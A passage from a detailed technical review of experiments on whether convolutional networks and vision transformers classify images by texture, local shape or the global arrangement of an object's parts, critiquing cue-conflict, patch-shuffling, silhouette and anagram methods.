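where the hats mark values for the new image. In the first term, a(x, y, z) is a trained network's response to the photograph of the object, at each position and in each channel. Matching these responses keeps the object's contours in place. In the second term, G is the Gram matrix of the texture photograph, which doesn't record position, so matching it spreads the texture over the whole image. The numbers α and β set the balance between the two.

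Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 textures. They excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same category, which left 1,200 for the analysis.

One of the images combines the shape of a tabby cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1 per cent probability of being "tabby cat", and the elephant skin alone an 81.4 per cent probability of being "Indian elephant". For the combined image, it gave 63.9 per cent to Indian elephant, 26.4 per cent to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 per cent to black swan. These were also the top three classes for the skin alone, in the same order. All other classes, including every kind of cat, shared about 0.1 per cent.

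Ten people looked at all 1,280 images in a dark cabin. On each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 (the main text says 300, but 200 matches the stated trial length) and a pattern of noise for 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback in the visual system, because the networks process an image in a single forward pass. Geirhos and colleagues asked people to click on the category they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

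They then computed

shape bias = n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture)),

where n(shape) is the number of images that a person or network assigned to the category of the shape, and n(texture) the number assigned to the category of the texture. The formula ignores all other answers.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
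| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. ResNet-50 can also learn to prefer shape, and reached a shape bias of 81 per cent when trained on stylised images. VGG-16 may be at the bottom of the table partly because this kind of synthesis gives VGG networks an advantage.

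### Texture over the whole picture

Style transfer puts elephant skin on the background as well as the cat, so if a network averages its last channels over all positions, the background also counts toward "elephant". Suppose the last layer has 49 positions, elephant skin adds 1 point for "elephant" wherever it appears, and the cat's contours add 3 points for "cat" at each of eight positions. With skin everywhere, "elephant" wins by 49 to 24. If the skin is only on the cat, which covers 20 positions, and the rest of the picture is white, "cat" wins by 24 to 20, even though skin and contours add the same points per position as before.

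In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested this by fading the background of the original images to white in six steps. They also changed the task to resemble one psychologists use with children. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image with the same shape but a different texture, and a third with the same texture but a different shape. They compared the responses in the network's second-to-last layer to see which of the other two images was more similar to the anchor.

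With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 matched by shape in only 2 per cent of trials, an even stronger texture bias than in the first experiment. With white backgrounds, it matched by shape slightly more often than by texture, and the vision transformers in the study matched by shape in 70 to 80 per cent of trials. The change of task doesn't explain the shift, because Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when the supervised networks classified the images in the original way.

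The white background might have favored shape, though. Two images with the same shape had white areas in the same places, and even a ResNet-50 with random weights matched images mostly by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. Every network still matched by shape more than half the time. The networks did this most often when the objects were small, perhaps because a larger object shows more of its texture. In another test, which used simple unfamiliar shapes filled with photographed textures, some networks matched more often by texture when the shapes were large.

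Geirhos and colleagues had run a related control, filling silhouettes with pieces of texture on a white background. The networks' texture bias weakened but did not disappear. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the bias remained because filling a silhouette erases everything inside the outline, such as a cat's eyes and the line of its jaw, and the new texture may include recognisable features of another animal. Their own masked images keep whatever inner contours survived the style transfer.

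The background therefore accounts for a good part of ResNet-50's texture bias, but it doesn't explain why ResNet-50 differs from people, who saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose shape almost every time. Tartaglini and colleagues mention one possible reason for the difference, that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background.

### Shapes inside the textures

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture cue in these images also carries colour, contours and parts of outlines. Rows of bottles contain the shapes of bottles, and a wall of clocks contains round faces and hands. A network that answers "clock" for an airplane covered in clock faces may therefore be recognising the shape of a small clock. This affects many of the images, because 11 of the 16 categories are man-made objects.

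Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for such leakage by comparing accuracy across classes. If the shape cue in the stylised images represents shape fairly, the classes that networks recognise well from it should also be the ones they recognise well from silhouettes and line drawings. This was mostly true for line drawings but hardly true for silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue should be unrelated to accuracy on silhouettes or line drawings, but it was somewhat correlated with both. The correlation suggests leakage, although some classes may simply be easier to recognise from any cue.

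Style transfer can also hide the shape. In one image, an elephant's texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. Participants named the shape correctly 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

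They had also counted a crowd of bottles as a texture from the start, so by their definition nothing has leaked. The objection is stronger against readers who take "texture" to mean only a surface such as fur or skin.

### Icons on the answer screen

The 16 icons on the answer screen were simple pictures of the categories, which people can tell apart mainly by their outlines. Tartaglini et al. and Burgert et al. both suggest that a person who noticed a cat's shape and an elephant's skin might have clicked the cat icon because it matched the shape. This could inflate the human figure of 95.9 per cent but not the networks' figures, since the networks never saw the icons.

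Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments, each with ten new participants. When they told people to ignore texture and answer by shape, the results were almost the same as with neutral instructions. When they told people to ignore shape and answer by texture, people still showed a substantial shape bias.

These controls make it unlikely that people were unsure which cue to use. They don't rule out an effect of the icons, which were part of the standard procedure. And if people can name the texture in only about 42 per cent of the images, those asked to answer by texture may have failed because they couldn't recognise it. That would be evidence of poor sensitivity to these textures, not of a preference for shape.

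### Sixteen labels out of a thousand

ResNet-50 normally chooses among 1,000 classes, but the experiment allows only 16 categories. If the network ranks rabbit first and cat second, the experiment records "cat", because rabbit isn't one of the 16. If the image has a cat's shape, that answer counts as recognising the shape, even though the network would ordinarily have labelled the image a rabbit.

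Kim and colleagues tested a set of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both with restricted labels and with all 1,000 classes available. With the restricted labels, the networks' answers matched the shape 20 per cent of the time on average and the texture 30 per cent. With all 1,000 classes, these figures fell to 4 and 21 per cent, so most answers matched neither cue.

The objection is sound, but correcting for it doesn't show that networks prefer shape. In Kim and colleagues' own figures, ResNet-50's preference for texture rises from 78 per cent with restricted labels to 81 or 82 per cent with all labels. Of the 14 convolutional networks they compared, only InceptionV3 moved towards shape. The restriction had made most of these networks look slightly less biased towards texture than they were.

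Results can vary a lot between copies of the same network. Kim and colleagues reported a shape bias of 26 per cent for AlexNet with restricted labels, while Geirhos and colleagues reported 42.9 per cent. The two groups probably used differently trained versions.

### A ratio without amounts

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2) = 80 per cent. A network that identifies the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent has the same shape bias, even though it recognises one of the two cues in every image and the first network does so in only 10 per cent.

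Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture, so it can rise just because a network matches the texture less often. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a shape bias of 23.2 per cent for its baseline network, which matched the shape in 14.4 per cent of answers, the texture in 47.7 per cent and neither in about 38 per cent. CORNet-R, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system, had a shape bias of 36.7 per cent. It matched the shape more often (19.6 per cent) but the texture much less often (33.8 per cent). The drop in texture matches alone would have raised the baseline's shape bias to about 30 per cent.

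A higher shape bias can mean that a network has become better at shape or worse at texture, as Doshi and colleagues point out. This ambiguity matters less for the original finding than for comparisons between networks, because ResNet-50 chose the texture's category three to four times as often as the shape's, regardless of how many of its answers matched neither.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to testing networks on images where texture and shape conflict. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in such images even if it depends mostly on the other one in ordinary photographs. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

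They used two operations for each kind of information:

- To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid of square patches and either shuffled the patches or rotated each one in place.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter or a Gaussian blur. Both replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but the bilateral filter gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. It smooths the fur on a cat's back while leaving most of the outline sharp.
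- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale or shuffled the colour channels.

The comparison with people used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from a list of written category names or answered "not clear". Using written names removed the problem of the icons. The table shows the accuracy of people and networks on the altered photographs as a share of their accuracy on the unaltered ones.

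| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
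| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer convolutional networks, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Burgert and colleagues treat the 3×3 shuffle as a test of global shape and the 6×6 shuffle as one of local shape. On that reading, an ordinary ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. People depend on these features in the same order, but their performance drops much less. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 28 and 62 per cent must come from training.

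Some of the gap between people and networks comes from how the networks were scored. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues counted the highest-scoring category instead, the basic ResNet-50 still scored lower after the 6×6 shuffle (36 per cent) than after the texture filter (84 per cent).

The choice of 16 broad categories matters more. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24 per cent after the 6×6 shuffle. The shuffle did more damage in 88 per cent of classes, but removing fine texture reduced accuracy by 38 per cent, nearly double the loss of about 20 per cent with 16 categories. ResNet-50 depended unusually heavily on texture for classes such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray and the bath towel. Its accuracy on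 zebras, spider's webs and stone walls held up unusually well after shuffling, as expected for classes with a distinctive pattern.

### What does a 6×6 shuffle remove?

Cutting a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 6×6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide. Cutting and shuffling the image this way disrupts local shape, since a cut can split a dog's eye in half, but the cuts also go through any texture whose elements are more than a few pixels wide.

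A rough calculation shows how much. If an element w pixels wide lies at a random place in the picture, it stays whole only if it falls entirely inside one patch. For patches of width p, the chance of this is about

((p − w) / p)².

When patches are 37.3 pixels wide, an element 5 pixels wide stays whole 75 per cent of the time, one 10 pixels wide 54 per cent, and one 20 pixels wide 22 per cent. Short hairs would mostly stay whole, but a leopard's large spots or the bricks in a wall would often be cut. The 3×3 grid has patches about 75 pixels wide, so an element 20 pixels wide stays whole 54 per cent of the time.

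BagNet-33 uses 33-pixel patches, and a 6×6 shuffle would cut about 99 per cent of randomly placed windows of that width. A network that worked exactly like BagNet-33 would therefore probably lose much of its accuracy too, so we can't tell from a large loss whether a network relies on local shape or coarse texture.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape their operations preserve. They scored the 6×6 shuffle at 100 per cent for texture and 18 per cent for shape. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within 11×11-pixel windows and by the amount of very fine detail in the whole image. Neither measure depends on whether larger elements stay whole, so random noise with the right contrast and fine detail could also score 100 per cent. Their measures of shape compare edges at matching positions, so moving a patch of fur lowers the shape score even though its texture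 is unchanged.

The two operations also removed unequal amounts of the cues they targeted. The bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the fine texture, whereas the shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape. This may explain part of the difference between keeping 80 per cent of accuracy and keeping 28 per cent. The alternative operations, including a Gaussian blur that left only 35 per cent of the texture, gave broadly similar results for different kinds of images, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

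Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of the seams between shuffled patches by drawing the seams from a shuffled image onto an unshuffled one. For the basic ResNet-50, seams from a 4×4 grid reduced accuracy to 81 per cent, while actual shuffling reduced it to 55. With an 8×8 grid, the seams reduced it to 54 per cent and shuffling to 7. They didn't report this control for the 6×6 grid, but its seams probably account for a substantial part of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 per cent of its accuracy with the 8×8 seams and 35 per cent with the shuffle, so the seams account for very little of that network's loss.

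The experiment does show that the basic ResNet-50 needs more than fine surface detail. It relies on patterns that a 37-pixel grid breaks up but a 75-pixel grid leaves mostly usable. Burgert and colleagues call these patterns local shape, but they acknowledge that features are continuous and that their operations cannot isolate any of them perfectly.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

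Style transfer needs classes with recognisable shapes and textures, so it would be hard to use on blood cells or farmland. Burgert and colleagues' operations work on any image. They applied them to ResNet-50 networks trained on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Since the collections have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy as

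relative accuracy = (A(altered) − A(chance)) / (A(original) − A(chance)),

which gives 1 for no loss and 0 for guessing.

For ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, and the texture filter and greyscale had little effect. The medical networks were less sensitive to shuffling and, in most collections, lost a lot of accuracy without colour. This makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. The networks for satellite images depended most on texture, and also lost accuracy without colour. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, have no outline of their own and look much the same throughout.

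The networks for medical and satellite images were trained only on those images. When Burgert and colleagues instead started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the satellite networks became somewhat more sensitive to shuffling and lost up to 20 per cent less accuracy without texture or colour. So some of the reliance on particular cues carries over from earlier training. All of these networks had the same design, so a claim that convolutional networks rely on texture, or on shape, is incomplete without specifying the images they were trained on.

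### Separate tests for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the cue-conflict test by giving each cue its own images. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as cheetah, strawberry and brain coral. It has 300 images per class, or 6,000 in total.

To make a shape image, they isolate the object, blur its surface and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them so that no visible grid remains. People then removed the images that had not worked, although the main results were much the same without this step. No image contains conflicting shape and texture cues.

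The benchmark keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes and scores a network by the rank it gives the correct one:

sensitivity = average of 1/r,

where r is the rank. If the correct class comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would treat second and hundredth place alike. Kim and colleagues compute one score S for the shape images and another, T, for the texture images. The texture preference is T/(S + T), which they report alongside the separate scores.

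People found these images much clearer than the originals. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the cue-conflict images. The comparison somewhat favours the new benchmark, because its 66 raters saw one cue at a time, while the 22 raters of the older images had to name two classes in the same picture.

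ResNet-50's texture preference was strong on the cue-conflict images, at 0.77, but not on REFINED-BIAS, at 0.49. The separate scores that Kim and colleagues list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 instead of 0.49.

REFINED-BIAS gives sensible scores for networks whose abilities are known in advance. BagNet-9, which uses only small patches 9 pixels wide, scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Scoring shape and texture separately also reveals differences that a ratio such as shape bias can hide. One ResNet-50 trained to resist large adversarial changes has a shape bias of 74 per cent on the cue-conflict images, against 22 per cent for the ordinary version. But its REFINED-BIAS scores for shape (0.43) and texture (0.50) are both lower than the ordinary network's, which doesn't support the idea that it recognises shapes better.

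The earlier figure of 0.77 could still be right, because it comes from images in which texture and shape conflict, while 0.49 comes from testing each cue on its own. Suppose the outline of an hourglass puts "hourglass" 5 points ahead of every other class, and cheetah fur puts "cheetah" 9 points ahead. Each class ranks first in its own test, so S and T are both 1 and the texture preference is 0.5. But if an image contained both the outline and the fur, "cheetah" would probably win.

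The choice of classes also affects the result. Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture, and aimed for cues that were equally easy to recognise. This is a fair way to compare networks, but it makes a value near 0.5 less informative about photographs in general. When they added classes without a distinctive cue, several training methods that should increase shape preference no longer had a statistically significant effect. They treat this as a reason to keep the classes distinctive, but it could equally mean that the findings apply only to such classes.

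Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, also put texture and shape in direct conflict, but used much simpler images. Small networks learned to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, in pictures 28 pixels wide with a plain background. Either texture or shape was enough to solve the training task. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

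This test avoids the textured background and the leaking shapes, so it addresses two of the objections. However, the texture-only images were textured all over, which again gives texture the advantage of covering more area. A small square also differs from a small circle mainly at its corners, while stripes differ from dots throughout the shape. Texture was probably the easier cue, and it is hard to infer much from this test about a network trained on a million photographs.

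### Facts and definitions

The results of these papers conflict less than their titles do. When Kim and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test in its original form, they obtained almost exactly the original figure for ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy after a 3×3 shuffle, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' proposal that texture matters more than *global* shape. Neither group found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends heavily on the outline of the whole object.

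Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as texture. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture can contain small shapes as long as its statistics stay the same across a region. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of an object's parts as local shape. Kim and colleagues require a pattern to repeat consistently in patches of different sizes, and call geometric structure that doesn't repeat shape. So when a network labels an airplane covered in clock faces "clock", it has followed texture by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but arguably local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition.

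*Position*, the published abstract of Kayyam's paper, also attributes part of the dispute to people confusing sensitivity to local contours with understanding global shape. It still concludes that standard convolutional networks prioritize texture.

It is still unclear whether fine surface texture or local shape decides the label when the two conflict in the same picture and are equally easy to recognise. A better definition can't answer this, and none of these experiments tests it on photographs of ordinary objects. The masked images of Tartaglini and colleagues come closest, since they confine the texture to the object and keep some of its inner contours, and ResNet-50 was almost evenly split between texture and shape on them. But nobody adjusted those images until the network could recognise each cue equally well on its own, as Kim and colleagues tried to do for their separate images.

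## Do networks use the overall arrangement of an object's parts?

A network can detect edges, curves and even whole parts of an object without using how those parts fit together. Suppose one channel detects the claw of a hammer, another detects a long straight handle, and the network computes

score(hammer) = 2 · claw + 1 · handle,

where each term is the channel's strongest response anywhere in the image. If both parts are clearly visible and each response is 1, the score is 3. It is still 3 if the claw sits halfway down the handle or lies next to it. Both channels detect shapes, but the network can't tell a hammer from a pile of hammer parts. To do that, its score would have to depend on a unit that is sensitive to the positions of both parts, like the car detector in InceptionV1.

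Neither shape bias nor patch shuffling can show whether a network uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Shape bias tests count "hammer" as a shape-based answer whether the network used the outline of the whole tool or only the claw. Shuffling moves the parts, but it also cuts through some of them and adds seams between the patches. To isolate the effect of the arrangement, researchers have to alter either the arrangement or the parts while keeping the other intact.

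Even then, a failure can be hard to interpret, because a network may have information about the whole shape but usually give other cues more weight. Baker, Lu and colleagues call this the "latency problem" in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). To get around it, they ran five experiments with VGG-19, some of which also used the older AlexNet. Both networks were trained on ImageNet.

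### Silhouettes, glass and outlines

First they filled 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, with the texture of something else. They included a camel with zebra stripes and a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4, so it usually matched neither. Its top three labels for an airplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". It gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

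The second experiment used photographs of 20 glass figurines, which have the shape of an object such as a goose or a piano but not its usual surface. Neither network's first choice was right for any of them. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for a shark and a grand piano, but it failed when Baker and colleagues tried five more glass pianos. Glass is also a misleading cue, since ImageNet has classes for glassware, and the wrong answers included "goblet" and "water jug".

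Outline drawings have no such surface, but VGG-19 did no better with them. It had the right label in its top five for 2 of 40 drawings, although people named them all easily. "Envelope" was its first or second label for 14, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. People see a closed line as the edge of something solid, but a network may treat the line itself as the object, which would explain answers such as "safety pin".

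Solid black silhouettes gave a different result. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 out of 40, and its first choice was right for 12. When Baker and colleagues reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for only 3, so the choice of objects doesn't explain the difference.

VGG-19 must have used some information about shape to label half of the silhouettes correctly, because nothing else distinguishes one black figure from another. Based on its mistakes, Baker and colleagues proposed that it recognises short pieces of contour but not how they fit together. When a bear's outline was simplified to mostly straight lines, VGG-19 confused it with a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch, which also have straight edges, rather than with other four-legged animals. It took a porcupine for a bald eagle, perhaps because the spines looked like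 feathers. The proposal could also explain why the network did better on man-made objects, many of which have a distinctive piece such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their overall proportions.

### Right pieces, wrong places

The fifth experiment tested this proposal with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of each silhouette, which preserved most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten students wrote down what they saw, first after looking for one second and then with unlimited time.

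| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The human figures for intact silhouettes come from 24 other objects. For the rearranged silhouettes, the text of the results gives 23 per cent after one second, but the scores for the six objects average 28 per cent, matching the abstract.

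VGG-19 missed only one of the rearranged silhouettes, the shirt, for which its top five labels included "sweatshirt". But on average it gave the correct label 2.26 times the probability when the silhouette was intact.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have "no access to global object shapes", which is a strong claim to base on six pictures and one network. The rearranged silhouettes still contained pieces as large as the claw of the hammer, so VGG-19 could have used the arrangement within each piece. The sawtooth edge also adds a misleading cue. The network's answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, which suggests that it responded to the jagged edge as if it were curly fur. Such a cue could outweigh information about the outline even if the network had it, which is the latency problem again. The rearranged silhouettes are better evidence than the sawtooth ones,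 because VGG-19 could recognise five of the six objects without their overall arrangement, while people mostly could not.

Baker and James Elder returned to the question in 2022 with "Frankensteins", silhouettes that have the right local features in the wrong places. They cut each silhouette across the middle and flipped the lower half. York University reports that the Frankensteins confused people but not the networks. Doshi and colleagues object that the flip doesn't work for symmetrical shapes, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in how the parts are arranged.

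More recent networks also do much worse than people when the outer contour is the only shape cue. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five high-performing networks labelled such objects by shape in 35 per cent of trials and by texture in 27 per cent. People were right in 87 per cent of trials when told to name the shape and 56 per cent when told to name the texture. The networks had no such instructions, but this can't explain the whole gap, because their answers matched either the shape or the texture in only about 61 per cent of trials.

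### Moving features instead of pixels

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided the seams of patch shuffling by rearranging a network's responses instead of the pixels. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a base network to label images. Its units have receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, so the smaller versions resemble BagNets.
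2. Freeze its weights and remove its final layers, so that it produces a grid with a list of feature responses at each position.
3. Train a follow-up network on this grid. Its three-by-three filters combine features from neighbouring positions, and its later units cover the whole image.
4. Train another follow-up network on a grid in which the lists have changed places.

The last step moves the lists without changing their contents. If one position responds strongly to an eye and the next to a muzzle, both responses are just as strong after the move, but they are no longer side by side. If networks only add up evidence from separate places, the follow-up network should add little, and moving the lists should make no difference.

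Farahat and colleagues used ImageNet, as well as 37,322 animal photographs in 50 classes and 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes. When the features were in their proper places, the follow-up network improved accuracy a little on both sets of photographs and a lot on the sketches, especially when the base network had small receptive fields. A version with one-by-one filters, which can't combine features from different positions, improved accuracy only slightly, so the extra layers alone were not the main cause. Scrambling the features' positions eliminated the improvement on photographs and reduced it on sketches.

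They also scrambled the features only during testing, using follow-up networks that had learned from the proper arrangement. Accuracy fell most on the sketches, less on ImageNet and least on the animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring features reduced accuracy much less, so the loss came mainly from disrupting relations over longer distances.

The result for ImageNet conceals large differences between classes. Farahat and colleagues measured these with

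scrambling ratio = F1 after scrambling / F1 before scrambling.

F1 combines how many images of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. If F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.04, for example, the ratio is 0.05. With the smallest receptive fields, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to about 0.91 across ImageNet classes. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected classes. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. For the animal photographs, the ratio ranged only from 0.61 to 0.96.

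So the same network can depend heavily on arrangement for one class and hardly at all for another. *Deep convolutional networks* used camels and violins to test a network trained on photographs, which usually contain texture. Networks trained on sketches, which have no texture, make more use of spatial relations.

But these relations don't extend very far. Even for sketches, enlarging the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 by 47 pixels, about 4 per cent of the image, had little effect. Farahat and colleagues also searched for the smallest crop of each image that a network could still label. From each corner, they took a crop with 75 per cent of the image's width and height, enlarged it to full size, and repeated this while the network gave the right answer. After four rounds, a crop has about 32 per cent of the original's width (0.75⁴) and a tenth of its area.

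The network with the largest receptive fields could recognize objects from smaller crops than the network with the smallest. In one image of a zebra, it needed only the face or some stripes. A unit that can combine the parts of a face gets strong evidence from a single face, while a network limited to 11-pixel patches has to collect weaker evidence from more of the image.

Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use the arrangement of parts to build features of intermediate size, but they found no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape. The crops alone can't show that global shape goes unused, since a network that recognises a zebra from its face might still use the legs and back when shown the whole animal. The receptive-field results, which don't depend on crops, also suggest that the networks don't capture global shape.

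### One set of pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues use anagrams to test arrangement on a larger scale, with pieces 64 pixels wide. The pictures come from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt.

At every step, Doshi and colleagues had the model predict the noise twice. The first prediction was for the current image, with a prompt for a wolf, for example. For the second, they rearranged the image's pieces, prompted the model for an elephant, and put the predicted noise back into the original arrangement. They updated the image using the sum of the two predictions, and it gradually came to fit both prompts.

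The configural shape score is the share of the 72 pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 17, and a SigLIP transformer, trained to match images with captions, solved 56. The highest-scoring of the 86 networks were transformers from the SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families, which learn from captions, and the DINOv2 family, which learns from images without labels. The best came close to the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

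A network can't easily get a high score without using arrangement, but a low score may have causes other than ignoring arrangement. The prompts asked for paintings with a simple black texture on a grey background, and some networks may recognise such pictures badly in any arrangement. A network that was right about 60 per cent of the pictures, with its errors spread at random, would solve only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the pairs, even if it used arrangement whenever it was right.

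Rearranging the pieces also creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might recognise the animal from these. This is unlikely for patterns up to 33 pixels wide, because BagNets process patches that cross the joins and score at most 5.5 per cent. But a unit with a receptive field of 100 pixels could detect an elephant's ear formed by two neighbouring pieces without any information about the rest of the elephant. A high score therefore shows that a network uses relations that extend beyond a BagNet's 33-pixel patches, but not necessarily that it uses the arrangement of the whole animal.

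The configural shape score measures something different from shape bias. Doshi and colleagues tested three training methods: using stylised images, using images with adversarial changes, and passing on only the strongest responses in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. A network can therefore follow texture less often without getting better at using the arrangement of parts. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

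Networks with higher configural shape scores tended to be more robust to noise (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias) and to rely more on the object than on its background (0.76 compared with 0.32). The networks also differ in size, design and training data, so these correlations don't show that using the arrangement of parts makes a network robust.

### Near and distant patches

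Vision transformers exchange information between patches through attention, in which each patch updates its list of responses with a weighted mixture of the other patches' lists. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in a DINOv2 network that normally scores 61 per cent. The network divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, they let each patch use only patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically, or only patches further away.

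The score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let patches in the middle layers interact only with nearby patches, but barely changed when they allowed only interactions between distant ones. These restrictions had less effect in the early and late layers. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which scores 24 per cent, was also less affected by losing interactions between distant patches. Doshi and colleagues infer that high scores depend on these long-range interactions, mainly in the middle of the network.

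However, the comparison between near and distant patches is uneven. A patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 patches within two steps, including itself, and 243 beyond them. Allowing only nearby patches removes about 95 per cent of the patches it could draw on, while allowing only distant ones removes 5 per cent. Two steps are also only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so some of the "long-range" interactions could take place inside a single piece. The smaller effect on the other transformer suggests that the amount of missing information isn't the whole explanation. Removing equal numbers of near and distant patches would be a fairer test.

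A second analysis doesn't depend on attention, so it also works for convolutional networks. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's responses were to the two pictures in a pair. They used 60 pairs with the same pieces but different animals, 60 with different pieces but the same animal, and 60 that shared neither.

In the early layers of an EVA-CLIP network that solved 56 of the anagrams, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar. Pictures of the same animal started to become more similar just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar through the final layer, where sharing an animal made only a slight difference. Across all the networks, those with higher scores grouped pictures more by animal in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and less by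 pieces (−0.70).

This is better evidence about arrangement than the attention experiment, because both pictures of an anagram contain the same pieces. But a network that recognises both animals correctly is likely to group pictures by animal in its last layer, so the correlations there partly measure the same thing as the score. The change in the middle layers is more informative, since it shows roughly where shared pieces no longer make the network treat two pictures as alike.

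### Two hundred networks and a silhouette

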